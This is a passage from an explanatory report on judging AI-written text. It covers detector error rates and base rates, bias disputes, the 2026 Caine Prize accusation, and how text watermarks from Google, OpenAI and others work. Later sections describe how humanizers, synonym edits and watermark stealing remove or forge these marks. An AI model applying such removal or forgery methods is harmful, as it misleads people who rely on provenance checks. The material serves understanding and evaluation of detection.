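At TV = 0.1 the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, barely better than guessing. The limit applies to every detector that judges one text at a time, including future ones.

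The theorem does not establish the TV for any real model, or that TV must shrink as models improve. Mitchell and colleagues noted that DetectGPT's AUROC stayed high even for the largest models then publicly available. They suggested that training models on human feedback, rather than only to predict text, could weaken any link between how capable a model is and how closely its text resembles human writing.

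The inequality can also be used to estimate TV from a detector's results. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram detected every AI passage written from a plain prompt and flagged no human ones, so TV for those texts must have been close to 1. Allowing for the small samples, it was probably at least about 0.9 for imitations and at least about 0.5 for Gemini's scientific imitations. These are minimum values because a better detector might find differences that Pangram missed. TV varies with the prompt and genre as well as the model, so no single ceiling applies to all AI text.

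Chakraborty and colleagues replied to Sadasivan and colleagues in 2023 that even a small difference between AI and human writing becomes detectable with enough text. Suppose a clue appears in 55% of AI posts and 45% of human posts, a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1 for this clue. One post is weak evidence, but an account with 100 independent posts would show the clue about 55 times if AI wrote them all and about 45 times if people did. Dividing accounts at 50 would misclassify about 16% of them. With 1,000 posts and a dividing line at 500, the error rate would be less than 0.1%.

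This is consistent with the ceiling if TV is measured for the whole collection of posts, because the collection has a much larger TV than a single post. Longer documents can help detection for the same reason, and both Binoculars and the commercial detectors that Jabarian and Imas tested did better with more words.

More text helps a detector only if human and AI writing differ statistically and each new sample adds evidence. A thousand copies of one post are no more informative than a single copy. An account that mixes human and AI posts will show any distinguishing feature at a rate between those of human and AI writing. Even a small difference may be enough for a platform checking an account with hundreds of posts, but it may not be enough for a teacher with one short essay.

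## When should a detector's verdict on a single document be believed?

A detector's flag is strong evidence that AI wrote a document only if the detector very rarely flags human writing of that kind. The less common AI text is among the documents it checks, the rarer these mistakes must be. Even a correct flag may not show misconduct, because current detectors also react to text that a person wrote and a model polished.

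### How many flags are right

Suppose a university checks 10,000 texts, 5% of them AI-written, with a detector that catches 98% of AI texts. The detector flags 490 of the 500 AI texts. If its false positive rate is 2%, it also flags 190 of the 9,500 human texts, so only 72% of its 680 flags are right and more than a quarter of the accused writers are innocent. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it flags about ten human texts and 98% of its flags are right.

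In general, if *b* is the base rate, *T* the true positive rate and *F* the false positive rate,

share of flags that are right = *bT* / (*bT* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

| AI-written texts | False positive rate | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 490 | 190 | 72% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 490 | about 10 | 98% |
| 20% | 2% | 1,960 | 160 | 92% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 1,960 | 8 | 99.6% |

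If only 1% of the texts are AI-written, about the share that Bestvater and colleagues found on .edu and .gov sites, the figures fall to 33% and 91%. Catching more AI text hardly helps. Even if the detector in the first row of the table caught every AI text, only 72% of its flags would be correct.

The calculation is easier to extend with odds. Before the check, the odds that a text is AI-written are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A flag multiplies those odds by *T*/*F*. At the higher false positive rate, this ratio is 49 and the odds become about 2.6 to 1. At the lower rate, it is 980 and the odds become about 52 to 1. Other evidence about the document can raise or lower the odds in the same way.

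The starting odds that a document is AI-written should fit that particular document. ChatGPT cannot have written a story published in 2018, so a flag on that story is almost certainly a mistake, however good the detector is.

### Why an average may not fit one writer

A false positive rate is an average over the texts in a test. Suppose that 2% of writers have a style that leads a detector to wrongly flag 5% of the texts they write themselves, and that it never wrongly flags anyone else. Its average false positive rate is 0.1%, the better of the two rates above. But if 5% of the texts those writers hand in are AI-written, only 51% of the flags on their texts are right. A writer in this group who hands in 20 honest essays has a 64% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent.

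A detector's error rate differs by genre, as Emi and Spero's test of Pangram on emails showed. A measured rate also goes out of date. The University of Kentucky warns that detectors' effectiveness shifts as AI tools change, often within a single semester.

Small tests can't establish very low error rates. If a detector flags none of *n* human texts, its true false positive rate on such texts could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or about 3% for a test of 100 essays.

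### When AI editing is allowed

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested how detectors score text that AI has edited. The researchers collected 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013 to 2015 and 336 from 2023 to 2025. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each abstract, rewrote it again with the full article for context, and wrote a new abstract from the article alone. Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero scored every version, with a threshold of 0.5.

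| Percentage flagged | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0 | 0 | 14.9 | 8.9 |
| AI rewrite of the abstract | 64.4 | 37.6 | 80.1 | 48.5 |
| AI rewrite with the article for context | 80.1 | 45.4 | 82.1 | 51.2 |
| New AI abstract from the article | 97.4 | 84.3 | 97.3 | 85.1 |

Neither detector flagged any original abstract written before ChatGPT. Their false positive rates on such text are therefore probably below 1%, unless they were trained on some of these abstracts.

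The flags on recent originals may not be errors, because some of the researchers may have used AI. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts but only 2% of those in chemistry, which Karr and colleagues see as a sign that detectors treat fields unevenly. Greater use of AI by recent theology authors seems a likelier explanation than a tendency to mistake theological prose for AI, because Pangram flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts. Pangram also caught fewer of the recent AI rewrites in chemistry (74%) than in theology (92%), but that difference is too small to explain the gap in flag rates.

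Whether a flag on a rewritten abstract is an error depends on the institution's rules. Pangram flagged 80% of the recent rewrites made from the abstract alone. Those flags are correct if the rules forbid AI wording, but wrong if they allow AI to polish an author's prose. The paper calls these edits "light", but the model was told to produce better, more human-sounding prose and was not limited to correcting grammar, so the figures probably overstate the risk to someone who uses AI only to fix grammar.

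Even if a detector never flags unaided writing, most of the documents it flags can therefore still be within the rules. Suppose a university that allows AI polishing receives 1,000 abstracts, of which 50 are fully AI-written, 200 are polished by AI and 750 are unaided. At its rates for the older abstracts, Pangram would flag about 49 of the fully AI-written ones, 129 of the polished ones and none of the unaided ones. Only 27% of the flagged abstracts would break the rules. A stricter threshold may not solve this. When Karr and colleagues raised Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of recent rewrites it flagged fell only from 85% to 80%.

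The two detectors often disagreed. Across all versions, Cohen's kappa was 0.50 for the older abstracts and 0.54 for the recent ones, mostly because GPTZero flagged far fewer rewrites than the other detector. GPT-5 Nano, a small general-purpose model that the researchers included for comparison, was much worse than either and flagged 47% of the older originals.

Detection fell sharply when Karr and colleagues ran the texts through a commercial humanizer, which rewrites AI text to disguise it. Neither detector then flagged more than 4% of the AI versions. The researchers did not check whether the rewritten texts still made sense. The newer Pangram 4 may do better, since the company reports that it catches nearly all text from 13 humanizers. In Karr and colleagues' experiment, an author who openly used AI to edit was more likely to be flagged than one who disguised their AI use. When an author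 has a reason to hide AI use, the lack of a flag is therefore weak evidence that they didn't use AI.

### Are detectors biased against some writers?

Liang and colleagues (2023) found that early detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native English writers, but were almost always right about essays by native speakers (recounted in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, 2026). This gap probably arose partly because many detectors of that time looked for predictable wording, and people writing in a second language often rely on common words. Early detectors also performed poorly in general, and none of the 14 that Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested reached 80% accuracy.

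Most studies of Pangram, a newer detector, have found no false positives on non-native English writing, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). The company reports none among 25,996 student essays, including some by English learners.

Timi Olagunju argued in Pan African Review's *AI learned from human writers now human writers are on trial* that detectors look for patterns associated with AI, and that predictable writing is not necessarily artificial. If Pangram mistook the careful English of the journal's contributors for AI writing, it should have flagged many older articles too. The blogger Cremieux checked this by running 150 articles from before 2024 through Pangram, which flagged none. The share of flagged articles then rose in 2024 and climbed steeply in 2025 and 2026. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) presents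 this as evidence against bias. The older articles would be a poor test if Pangram had been trained on them, but the company's chief executive, Max Spero, told Cremieux that it had not.

Finding no flags in 150 articles makes an error rate near the 61% from 2023 very unlikely for this kind of writing. The result is less reassuring about a single accusation, because it is also compatible with a true error rate of up to 2%, and at 2% more than a quarter of the flags in the first example were wrong.

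Unfair checking can harm a group even when the detector is equally accurate for everyone. If people scan Black authors' work more often, Black authors will receive more false flags. NPR reports that all the authors accused in the literary prize disputes of 2026 were nonwhite, and Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize for African Writing, calls the pattern racism. Chakrabarty (2026) replies in *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative?* that he knows of no research showing racial bias in the best current detectors. The two claims can both be true, because hers is about people's choices and his is about software. Testing her claim would require a record of every text that people chose to scan, including those that passed.

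### The Caine Prize story

Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, a Zimbabwean writer, won the £10,000 Caine Prize in October 2026 for his story "The Blue Fighter". Days later, an article by Vauhini Vara in The Atlantic reported that Pangram had flagged almost the whole story as AI-generated. Kundizeza denied using AI. The BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026) reports that Wakatama said the magazine should have investigated further before publishing. She had learned of the allegation on a Friday, and the article appeared that Sunday.

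The Caine Prize says its trustees opened a review on 11 October and announced a month later that the award stood. Investigators interviewed the people involved and examined drafts and document timestamps. NPR reports that they found Kundizeza had worked on the story for a total of 27 hours.

The Atlantic defended its article by noting that Pangram had judged all 25 previous winners to be fully human. That comparison is useful because it uses the right genre, but the sample is small. A detector that flags none of 25 human stories could still have a false positive rate of about 11% on similar stories. If a winning story had a 5% chance of being AI-written before testing, a flag from a detector with that rate would raise the chance to only 31%. Pangram's claimed rate, one error in 24,000 according to The Week's *Pangram* (2026), would raise it above 99.9%. The strength of the accusation therefore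 depended almost entirely on whether the company's average applied to this story.

Chakrabarty, who studies AI writing, offered a closer comparison. Pangram judged two of Kundizeza's earlier stories, from 2018 and 2021, to be human, but flagged a guest post he published in 2025. The earlier stories are some evidence that Pangram does not flag everything he writes. The flag on the post adds less, because a recent change of style could cause a false flag on both the post and the disputed text. Kundizeza had already objected to such comparisons, arguing in Mutsaka (2026), *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*, that writers use different styles and can improve substantially in five years or more.

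Chakrabarty also wondered whether Kundizeza had used Grammarly, a writing tool that now includes generative AI, for line editing. That could explain both the flag and the hours of work, but it is speculation. The review had better evidence than Pangram's score, and long work over several drafts is hard to reconcile with a story that a chatbot generated in one go. The case shows that a writer with good records can answer a flag, and that publishing the flag first can leave lasting suspicion even after a successful defence, but one disputed case cannot show how often Pangram is wrong.

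### One essay with contradictory verdicts

A reader accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI in a year-old essay, citing Pangram's verdict on a section of about 300 words. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) reports that the detector labeled that section 100% AI-written with high confidence, but labeled the whole essay of about 5,000 words 100% human, also with high confidence. When he split the flagged section into smaller pieces, Pangram labeled those human too. DeBoer says he used no AI for any of the essay.

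A detector can reasonably change its verdict when given more or less text. But these verdicts cannot all be right, so at least one of the "high confidence" labels was misplaced. An accuser could publish the report on the section, and the author could publish the report on the whole essay, each to support their own side.

Many readers also mistake the percentage for a measure of certainty. "100% AI" is Pangram's estimate of how much of the text is AI-written, and a separate label indicates confidence. A 100% result can still be wrong, so it isn't proof.

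Whitcomb's main reply to critics of Pangram is that its errors are rare. He cites the company's figures of about 0.02% for false positives and about 1.5% for misses on passages of 50 to 99 words. He also submitted 80,000 words of his own writing, including two unpublished novels from before ChatGPT, and Pangram flagged none of it. He acknowledges that one writer's style may not be typical. He adds that some people who report false positives don't supply the text.

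Detector errors could be rare even if deBoer's account is true, because people can search for them. An author with 1,000 essays of 5,000 words has published nearly 17,000 sections of 300 words. At a false positive rate of 0.02%, a hostile reader who scanned every section would find about three false flags. The reader might then publish one without mentioning the thousands of sections that passed, so a flag that somebody searched for is much weaker evidence of AI writing.

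### What "accuracy" permits a user to conclude

The linguist Emily Bender argues in *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026) that people misread claims about Pangram's accuracy. A high score on a test is not the probability that a verdict on one new text is right. She adds that the false positive rate and the miss rate are each misleading alone.

Bender criticizes Pangram for publishing case studies that each give only one of the two error rates. One reports that it caught 998 of 1,000 texts by Gemini 3.8 Flash, and another reports no errors on 25,996 student essays. She finds a perfect result suspicious because it often means that researchers set up the test badly or that test texts leaked into the training data. She also objects to a company article on AI-written prize-winning fiction whose only evidence is Pangram's own scores. That reasoning is circular because the reliability of those scores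 is what is in dispute.

Her complaint about one-sided reporting is fair to the case studies, but Pangram's technical reports give both rates, and Epoch AI measured both independently. The perfect score could be due to chance. At the company's claimed false positive rate of 0.0041%, a test on 25,996 human essays would produce about one error on average, and no errors about a third of the time. Leaked test data remains possible, but the perfect score alone is not a sign of it.

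Bender's central point holds despite these replies. Good average accuracy in a test justifies some trust in a detector, but applying that average to a single document requires evidence that the document resembles those in the test and an estimate of the base rate of AI-written text.

### How the prospect of a scan affects writers

Daniel Tabach's small experiment, *Can Humans Detect AI?*, found little sign that the threat of detection discourages AI use. Tabach gave 21 writers access to a Claude chatbot and warned 12 of them about a scan for AI. Both groups copied heavily from the chatbot. On a scale from 0 to 1 for word-for-word overlap with its answers, the unwarned writers averaged 0.978 and the warned ones 0.953. Tabach also found no difference between the groups in the measured features of their style.

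Judges still chose the warned writers' pieces as human slightly more often. Tabach's significance test treats the 1,999 choices as independent, but they cover only 41 texts, so a few unusually natural pieces could have produced the result. The writers also faced no penalty. Tabach cites a study in which plagiarism among medical students fell from 21% to 2% after their school introduced detection software together with penalties. But students know how to avoid plagiarism, while an honest writer may not know how to avoid sounding like AI.

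Some honest writers revise their work to avoid being flagged. The Week quotes the journalist Alex Kirshner, who checks articles with Pangram before publication and has rewritten his own sentences so that they would pass. Moorhouse and Jia (2026), in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy*, describe a market that sells AI-likelihood scores to anxious students. They report that some universities set explicit score thresholds for possible disciplinary action, which gives students a reason to revise their writing to lower their scores.

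### What should support a flag

Other universities have stopped using detectors. *Catching the wrong students*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, lists UCLA and UC San Diego as stopping in 2024, Waterloo in 2025 and Curtin in 2026. Waterloo cited unreliability and the risk of wrongful accusations.

Academic misconduct cases commonly use the "balance of probabilities" standard, meaning that misconduct must be more likely than not. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* notes that the burden of proof is on the university. *Heads we win, tails you lose* argues that a detector score can never meet this standard, because nobody can test a detector on real submissions of unknown origin. As a claim about probability, this goes too far. If researchers have tested a detector on enough similar texts of known authorship, and AI use is not very rare, a flag can make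 AI authorship much more likely than not. The argument is stronger when the rules allow some AI use, because the score does not show who supplied the ideas or whether the editing was permitted. A student also cannot examine or rebut the reasons behind a bare score.

A second detector's agreement adds less evidence than it seems to. Pangram's and GPTZero's scores correlated above 0.7 before humanization in Karr and colleagues' data, so the same features of a text may mislead both. *Heads we win, tails you lose* warns that running several tools, or comparing the text with a student's past work, invites confirmation bias. A checker who already suspects a student can keep looking until something seems to confirm the suspicion.

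Drafts and version history are better evidence because they record how someone produced the text. Suppose a detector's flag has raised the odds of AI authorship to 52 to 1, but the document's history shows gradual writing and revision of a kind 100 times more likely from a human author. The odds fall to about 1 to 2, so human authorship is now more likely. Finished pages that appear all at once are only weak evidence of AI authorship, because the author may have written them in another program. Missing drafts are also weak evidence, because many honest writers don't keep them.

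A conversation can test whether the author understands the work and can explain particular choices. It can also reveal permitted help, such as translation, that would account for the flag, so the checker should ask about such help before alleging misconduct. A nervous student may explain honest work badly. Karr and colleagues recommend considering the author's explanation together with drafts, revision history and any disclosed AI use.

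The Commonwealth Foundation's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* describes such a process. After allegations about that year's winners, the foundation treated detectors as useful but not conclusive on their own. It discussed the creative process with each regional winner, examined working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and concluded that AI had not written the stories. By contrast, the organizers of the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary award, dropped Thélyson Orélien's novel from their longlist after investigating, although he denies using AI.

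This evidence is easier to collect if writers know the rules before they start. The Caine Prize will require AI declarations from publishers who submit stories and from shortlisted writers, and will issue a policy on AI use, according to *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026). A university could likewise state which uses of AI it allows and ask students to keep their drafts.

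## How does text watermarking work, and how reliable is it?

A watermark can give very strong evidence that a particular company's model chose many of the words in a long, unedited passage. It is much less reliable for short texts, exact facts and code, and moderate editing can hide it. When OpenAI tested its own watermark in 2026, replacing a quarter of the words with synonyms cut the share of passages detected from 92% to 17%.

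Detectors look for existing differences between human and AI writing, whereas a watermark adds one on purpose, so it could still work if a model learned to write exactly like a person. The theoretical limit on detectors' performance therefore doesn't apply to someone who holds the watermark's key.

### Replacing chance with a key

A language model often has several reasonable choices for the next word. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice. In a watermarked model, a calculation based on a secret key and the preceding few words determines it instead. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the words match it more often than expected by chance.

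Anthropic compares text watermarking to a game of Monopoly in which the moves come from the digits of pi, starting at an arbitrary place, instead of from a die. The players would notice no difference, but anyone who knew pi could look at a record of the moves afterwards and work out where they came from.

The mark consists only of word choices, with no hidden characters, so it survives copying and reformatting.

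### A favored list for every word

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that gives some words a small advantage. For each new token:

1. The model scores every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. A secret function turns the previous token into a number, which determines a random-looking list of favored tokens, such as half the vocabulary.
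3. The program adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every favored token.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random.

The list changes with the previous token, so a word that has the advantage in one place may not have it in the next.

With δ = 2, the bonus multiplies a favored token's weight by about 7.4 before the program rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "grey" is on the list, its probability rises from 50% to 88%. The bonus matters far less when one word is almost certain. If "Berlin" has a 99.9% probability of following "The capital of Germany is", its probability falls only to 99.3% even when it is off the list and every alternative is on it.

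Kirchenbauer and colleagues also described a simpler version that bans every token that isn't on the list. It produces a stronger watermark, but it could prevent a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

Both versions change the model's probabilities. A larger bonus makes the watermark easier to detect but also makes the model more likely to produce words it otherwise would not have.

### Testing 200 tokens

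A person who doesn't know the lists will still use favored tokens by accident. If each list covers half the vocabulary, about half the tokens in an unmarked text should be on it. The test measures how far the count exceeds this:

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)),

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text, *G* is the number that were on the list, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that each list covers. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation in the count.

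Suppose 130 of 200 tokens were on the list. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. The excess of 30 gives *z* = 4.24, a score that about one in 90,000 unmarked texts would reach by chance.

The table shows what happens when the share stays at 65% and only the length changes.

| Tokens | Expected on the list by chance | Actually on the list | *z* | Unmarked texts that score this high |
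|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 32.5 (an average) | 2.12 | 1 in 59 |
| 100 | 50 | 65 | 3.00 | 1 in 740 |
| 200 | 100 | 130 | 4.24 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 400 | 200 | 260 | 6.00 | 1 in a billion |

A 65% share is unremarkable in a short text, just as 13 heads in 20 coin tosses would be. For a given share, the score grows with the square root of the text's length, so doubling the score takes a text four times as long.

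Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting a text as marked when *z* exceeds 4, which gives a theoretical false positive rate of 0.003%. If 65% of its tokens are on the list, a text needs about 178 tokens, or roughly 130 English words, to reach that threshold. The researchers' marked texts usually had a higher share. In about 500 passages of 200 tokens generated by OPT-1.3B, a small open model, an average of 159.5 tokens were on the list, and the test caught 98.4% of them.

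### Aaronson's keyed sampling

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had proposed a different approach in 2022, while working at OpenAI. It leaves the model's probabilities alone and uses the key only to replace the random draw:

1. The model gives each possible token *i* a probability *p*ᵢ.
2. The key and the preceding words give each token a random-looking number *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1.
3. The program picks the token with the largest value of *r*ᵢ^(1/*p*ᵢ).

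These invented numbers show one choice.

| Token | Probability *p* | Keyed number *r* | *r*^(1/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.001 |

"Overcast" wins because its keyed number is high, even though "grey" was more likely. Different preceding words would produce different numbers, and overall "grey" would win half the time.

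The exponent penalizes unlikely tokens just enough that each token *i* is chosen with probability *p*ᵢ. Picking the largest *r*ᵢ^(1/*p*ᵢ) is the same as picking the smallest −ln(*r*ᵢ)/*p*ᵢ, which behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate *p*ᵢ. When the rates of several such events add up to 1, event *i* happens first with probability *p*ᵢ.

A checker recalculates *r* for each token in a text. These values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in unmarked text but tend to be high in marked text. The checker adds up −ln(1 − *r*), which averages 1 per token in unmarked text. In marked text, it averages 1.5 per token when the model had two equally likely tokens to choose from and 2.08 when it had four. If the model had two equally likely options for every token in a 200-token passage, the total would be about 300. Unmarked text of the same length would total about 200, with a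 standard deviation of 14.

The scheme can reduce variety even though each choice follows the model's probabilities. With the same key and preceding words, it always picks the same token, so repeating a prompt can produce the same answer. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (December 2026) describes a watermark that uses the same sampling method and addresses this problem by choosing one of several hidden sets of keys for each request.

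### A tournament between words

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which chooses each token through a knockout tournament. The watermarking key and the previous four tokens determine a series of functions, each of which gives every possible token a score of 0 or 1. Each round uses the scores from the next function in the series to decide which tokens advance.

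The AI educator Sebastian Raschka illustrates the process with three rounds and four possible words.

| Token | Probability | Round 1 score | Round 2 score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| overcast | 30% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| gloomy | 15% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cloudy | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The program first draws eight candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities, so likely words can appear several times. It then pairs them, and the word with the higher score wins each match, with ties broken at random. In the first round of Raschka's example, "cloudy" ties with "grey" and advances, "grey" beats "overcast", "overcast" ties with "gloomy" and advances, and "grey" is paired with another "grey". In the second round, "grey" ties with "cloudy" and advances, and "overcast" beats the other "grey". "Grey" then beats "overcast" 1 to 0 in the final, and the model writes "grey".

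Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. That many rounds would require more than a billion draws per token, but an equivalent calculation avoids this. To test a text, the checker averages its tokens' scores across all rounds. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text scores higher because winners tend to have more 1s. With the probabilities in the table, the winning word would have a 1 in the first round about 66% of the time, averaged over many keys. Later rounds add less evidence because each round reduces the variety among the candidates.

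When each match has two words, the tournament preserves the model's probabilities on average, because every candidate comes from the model's own distribution and the key is equally likely to favor either word. But for any one key and context, the tournament favors some words over others, which lets a key holder detect the mark. Matches with more than two words leave a stronger mark but change the average probabilities and can lower quality.

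### Twenty million Gemini responses

Dathathri and colleagues tested whether users would notice the two-competitor version. Google sent a random share of queries to a watermarked Gemini model and an equal number to an unmarked one, then analysed users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of nearly 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

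The rates count only feedback that users chose to give, and no user saw the marked and unmarked versions together. In a smaller experiment, raters compared marked and unmarked answers by the open model Gemma 7B to 3,000 questions, and had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The watermark also made Gemma only 0.57% slower. Together, the user feedback and the raters' comparisons are good evidence that ordinary users lose little or nothing in the quality of individual answers. However, Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the watermark makes different responses to the same prompt somewhat more alike.

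The live trial measured quality, so the evidence on detection comes from separate tests with Gemma and Mistral models. At a 1% false positive rate, SynthID-Text detected more watermarked passages than Aaronson-style sampling for passages of the same length. Its advantage was larger when the models had less freedom in choosing words. When set to alter the models' word probabilities, SynthID-Text also detected more passages than Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme for the same loss of quality.

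The researchers also let the checker leave uncertain texts unclassified. It could then catch 95% of the watermarked texts it classified, at a 1% false positive rate. This suits users who can check the unclear texts another way.

### When there is only one right word

A watermark needs places where the model can choose between tokens without much effect on the text. This freedom is called entropy. It is high when many next tokens are plausible and close to zero when one is almost certain, as in Anthropic's examples "2 + 2 =" and "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…". If the model writes "4" or "Mathematica", that token is no evidence of the key, because a person would have written the same thing.

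The effect on the *z*-test is large. If 65% of the tokens in a 200-token passage are on the favored list, *z* is 4.24. If half the tokens have only one acceptable option, about half of those will be on the list by chance. With 65% of the other tokens still on the list, the overall share falls to 57.5% and *z* falls to 2.12. Cutting the original passage to a quarter of its length would lower *z* by the same amount.

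Proofreading leaves even less room for a mark. If Claude corrects only 20 tokens in a 500-token essay, only those 20 can carry its mark. If 65% of them are on the favored list, the test would give an average *z* of 0.27 for the whole essay. Computer code also usually allows few free choices, although Anthropic points out that comments in the code can carry a mark.

The misses in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiment fit this explanation. Most were low-entropy passages, typically ones where the model had reproduced human writing from its training data. The test missed none of the passages in the top three quarters by entropy.

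More capable models may be harder to watermark. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human feedback can reduce variety further. The predictability that Sui found in instruction-trained models may help a detector, but it leaves fewer word choices for embedding a watermark.

### What Claude's mark can show

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the company, a test with the watermark key can show only how likely it is that Claude was involved in producing at least part of a text.

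A positive result does not show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. For example, if a person writes a story in Portuguese and Claude translates it into English, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries a full watermark even though the plot, characters and images are the person's. The watermark also contains no information about who used Claude or what they asked for.

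A negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text. The text may be too short, Claude may have changed too little of it, or another company's model may have written it using a different key or no watermark.

Readers also can't convert the strength of the mark into a percentage of AI writing. A long text with one fully AI-written section may get the same score as a shorter one that Claude lightly edited throughout. Factual passages weaken the signal further, even if Claude wrote all of them.

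Someone still has to find out what the model did to a watermarked text and whether the rules allowed it, just as they do when a detector flags a text.

### OpenAI's tests of edited text

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (October 2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. OpenAI's own scheme, textGrain, uses a key to shift the odds between words while leaving some of the choice to chance. An interview with Xiang Li, the first author of its technical report, gives a simplified example in which a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and half lower it to 30%, so the average across keys stays at 50%. A budget limits how much the watermark may reduce the model's freedom to choose between words.

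*AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊 [Fan], 2026) contains the interview and reports OpenAI's editing tests. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) gives the figures for different lengths, all for a target false positive rate of 1%.

| Passages tested | Watermarks found |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens, unedited | About 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens, unedited | About 95% |
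| Editing test, 400 tokens, before editing | 92% |
| Same test, synonyms for 10% of words | 66% |
| Same test, synonyms for 25% of words | 17% |

Detection was substantially lower for mathematics. Translation, paraphrasing and cutting a text short can also lead to misses.

Small edits do so much damage because the check on each word depends on the preceding words as well as the key. Changing one word therefore spoils the check on that word and on the next few. In a scheme that uses the previous four tokens, such as SynthID-Text, changing a tenth of the tokens at random leaves about 59% of the checks intact, and changing a quarter leaves about 24%.

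Kirchenbauer and colleagues were more hopeful in 2023, calculating that removing the watermark from a 1,000-token text would require changing roughly a quarter of its tokens or more. They assumed the strict version of their scheme, in which every token is on the favored list. OpenAI tested shorter passages with a weaker watermark, which is closer to what real chatbot users receive.

OpenAI reported that textGrain matched or exceeded the other schemes it tried, including SynthID-Text. Mistral later reported that it could detect 91% to 95% of 256-token passages carrying its own watermark, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and that this was better than both textGrain and SynthID-Text. Both companies ran their own comparisons, and the results depend on the model, the texts and how much each scheme reduces the variety of the output. An independent test would be more convincing, especially if it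 included text that had been edited in ordinary ways.

Li thinks textGrain is mainly useful for catching people who paste in AI text unchanged. That could still cover a lot of AI text, since many people don't try to hide that they used AI. But an honest writer who revises a chatbot's draft may remove the watermark by accident, so a lost watermark isn't evidence that the writer meant to deceive anyone.

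### Removal and forgery

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang et al., 2023) proves that no watermark can survive every rewrite that preserves a text's quality, if two assumptions hold. The first is that the person rewriting the text can judge whether each new version is still good enough. The second is that this person can make small changes that often preserve quality, and that enough of them can turn one good answer into almost any other.

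After many changes, the answer is still good but has little connection to the original. A useful watermark must leave nearly all possible good answers unmarked, or it would often flag text that the model never wrote, so the final version is unlikely to carry the mark. An attacker can do this without knowing the key or the scheme.

The theorem's assumptions don't always hold. Some tasks have only a few good answers, and no series of small changes leads from one to another, although those tasks also leave little room for a watermark. For other tasks, judging the quality of a text may be as hard as writing it. The theorem also doesn't prove that removing a watermark always takes little effort, so a watermark may still deter someone who wants to save work.

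Anthropic expects some of the watermark to survive light editing but accepts that replacing every word will remove it. It adds that people could then dispute whether the text is still AI-generated. That argument is reasonable if only the wording matters, but it is less helpful when readers want a person's judgment, because a reworded assessment can contain the same opinions as the model's original.

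Attackers can also put a watermark on text that the model never produced. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev learned enough from marked outputs, without the key, to imitate or remove several favored-list watermarks, succeeding more than 80% of the time on average. Dathathri and colleagues list forgery among the weaknesses of watermarks like theirs, and a study for the European Commission (2026) includes being hard to forge in its definition of a reliable mark.

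Forgery undermines a watermark's most useful property, the strength of a positive result. The *z*-test can rule out chance as the explanation for a match, but it can't rule out that someone forged it. If someone has a motive to discredit a writer, even an extremely high score needs support from other evidence.

### Why the key matters, and what the error rate means

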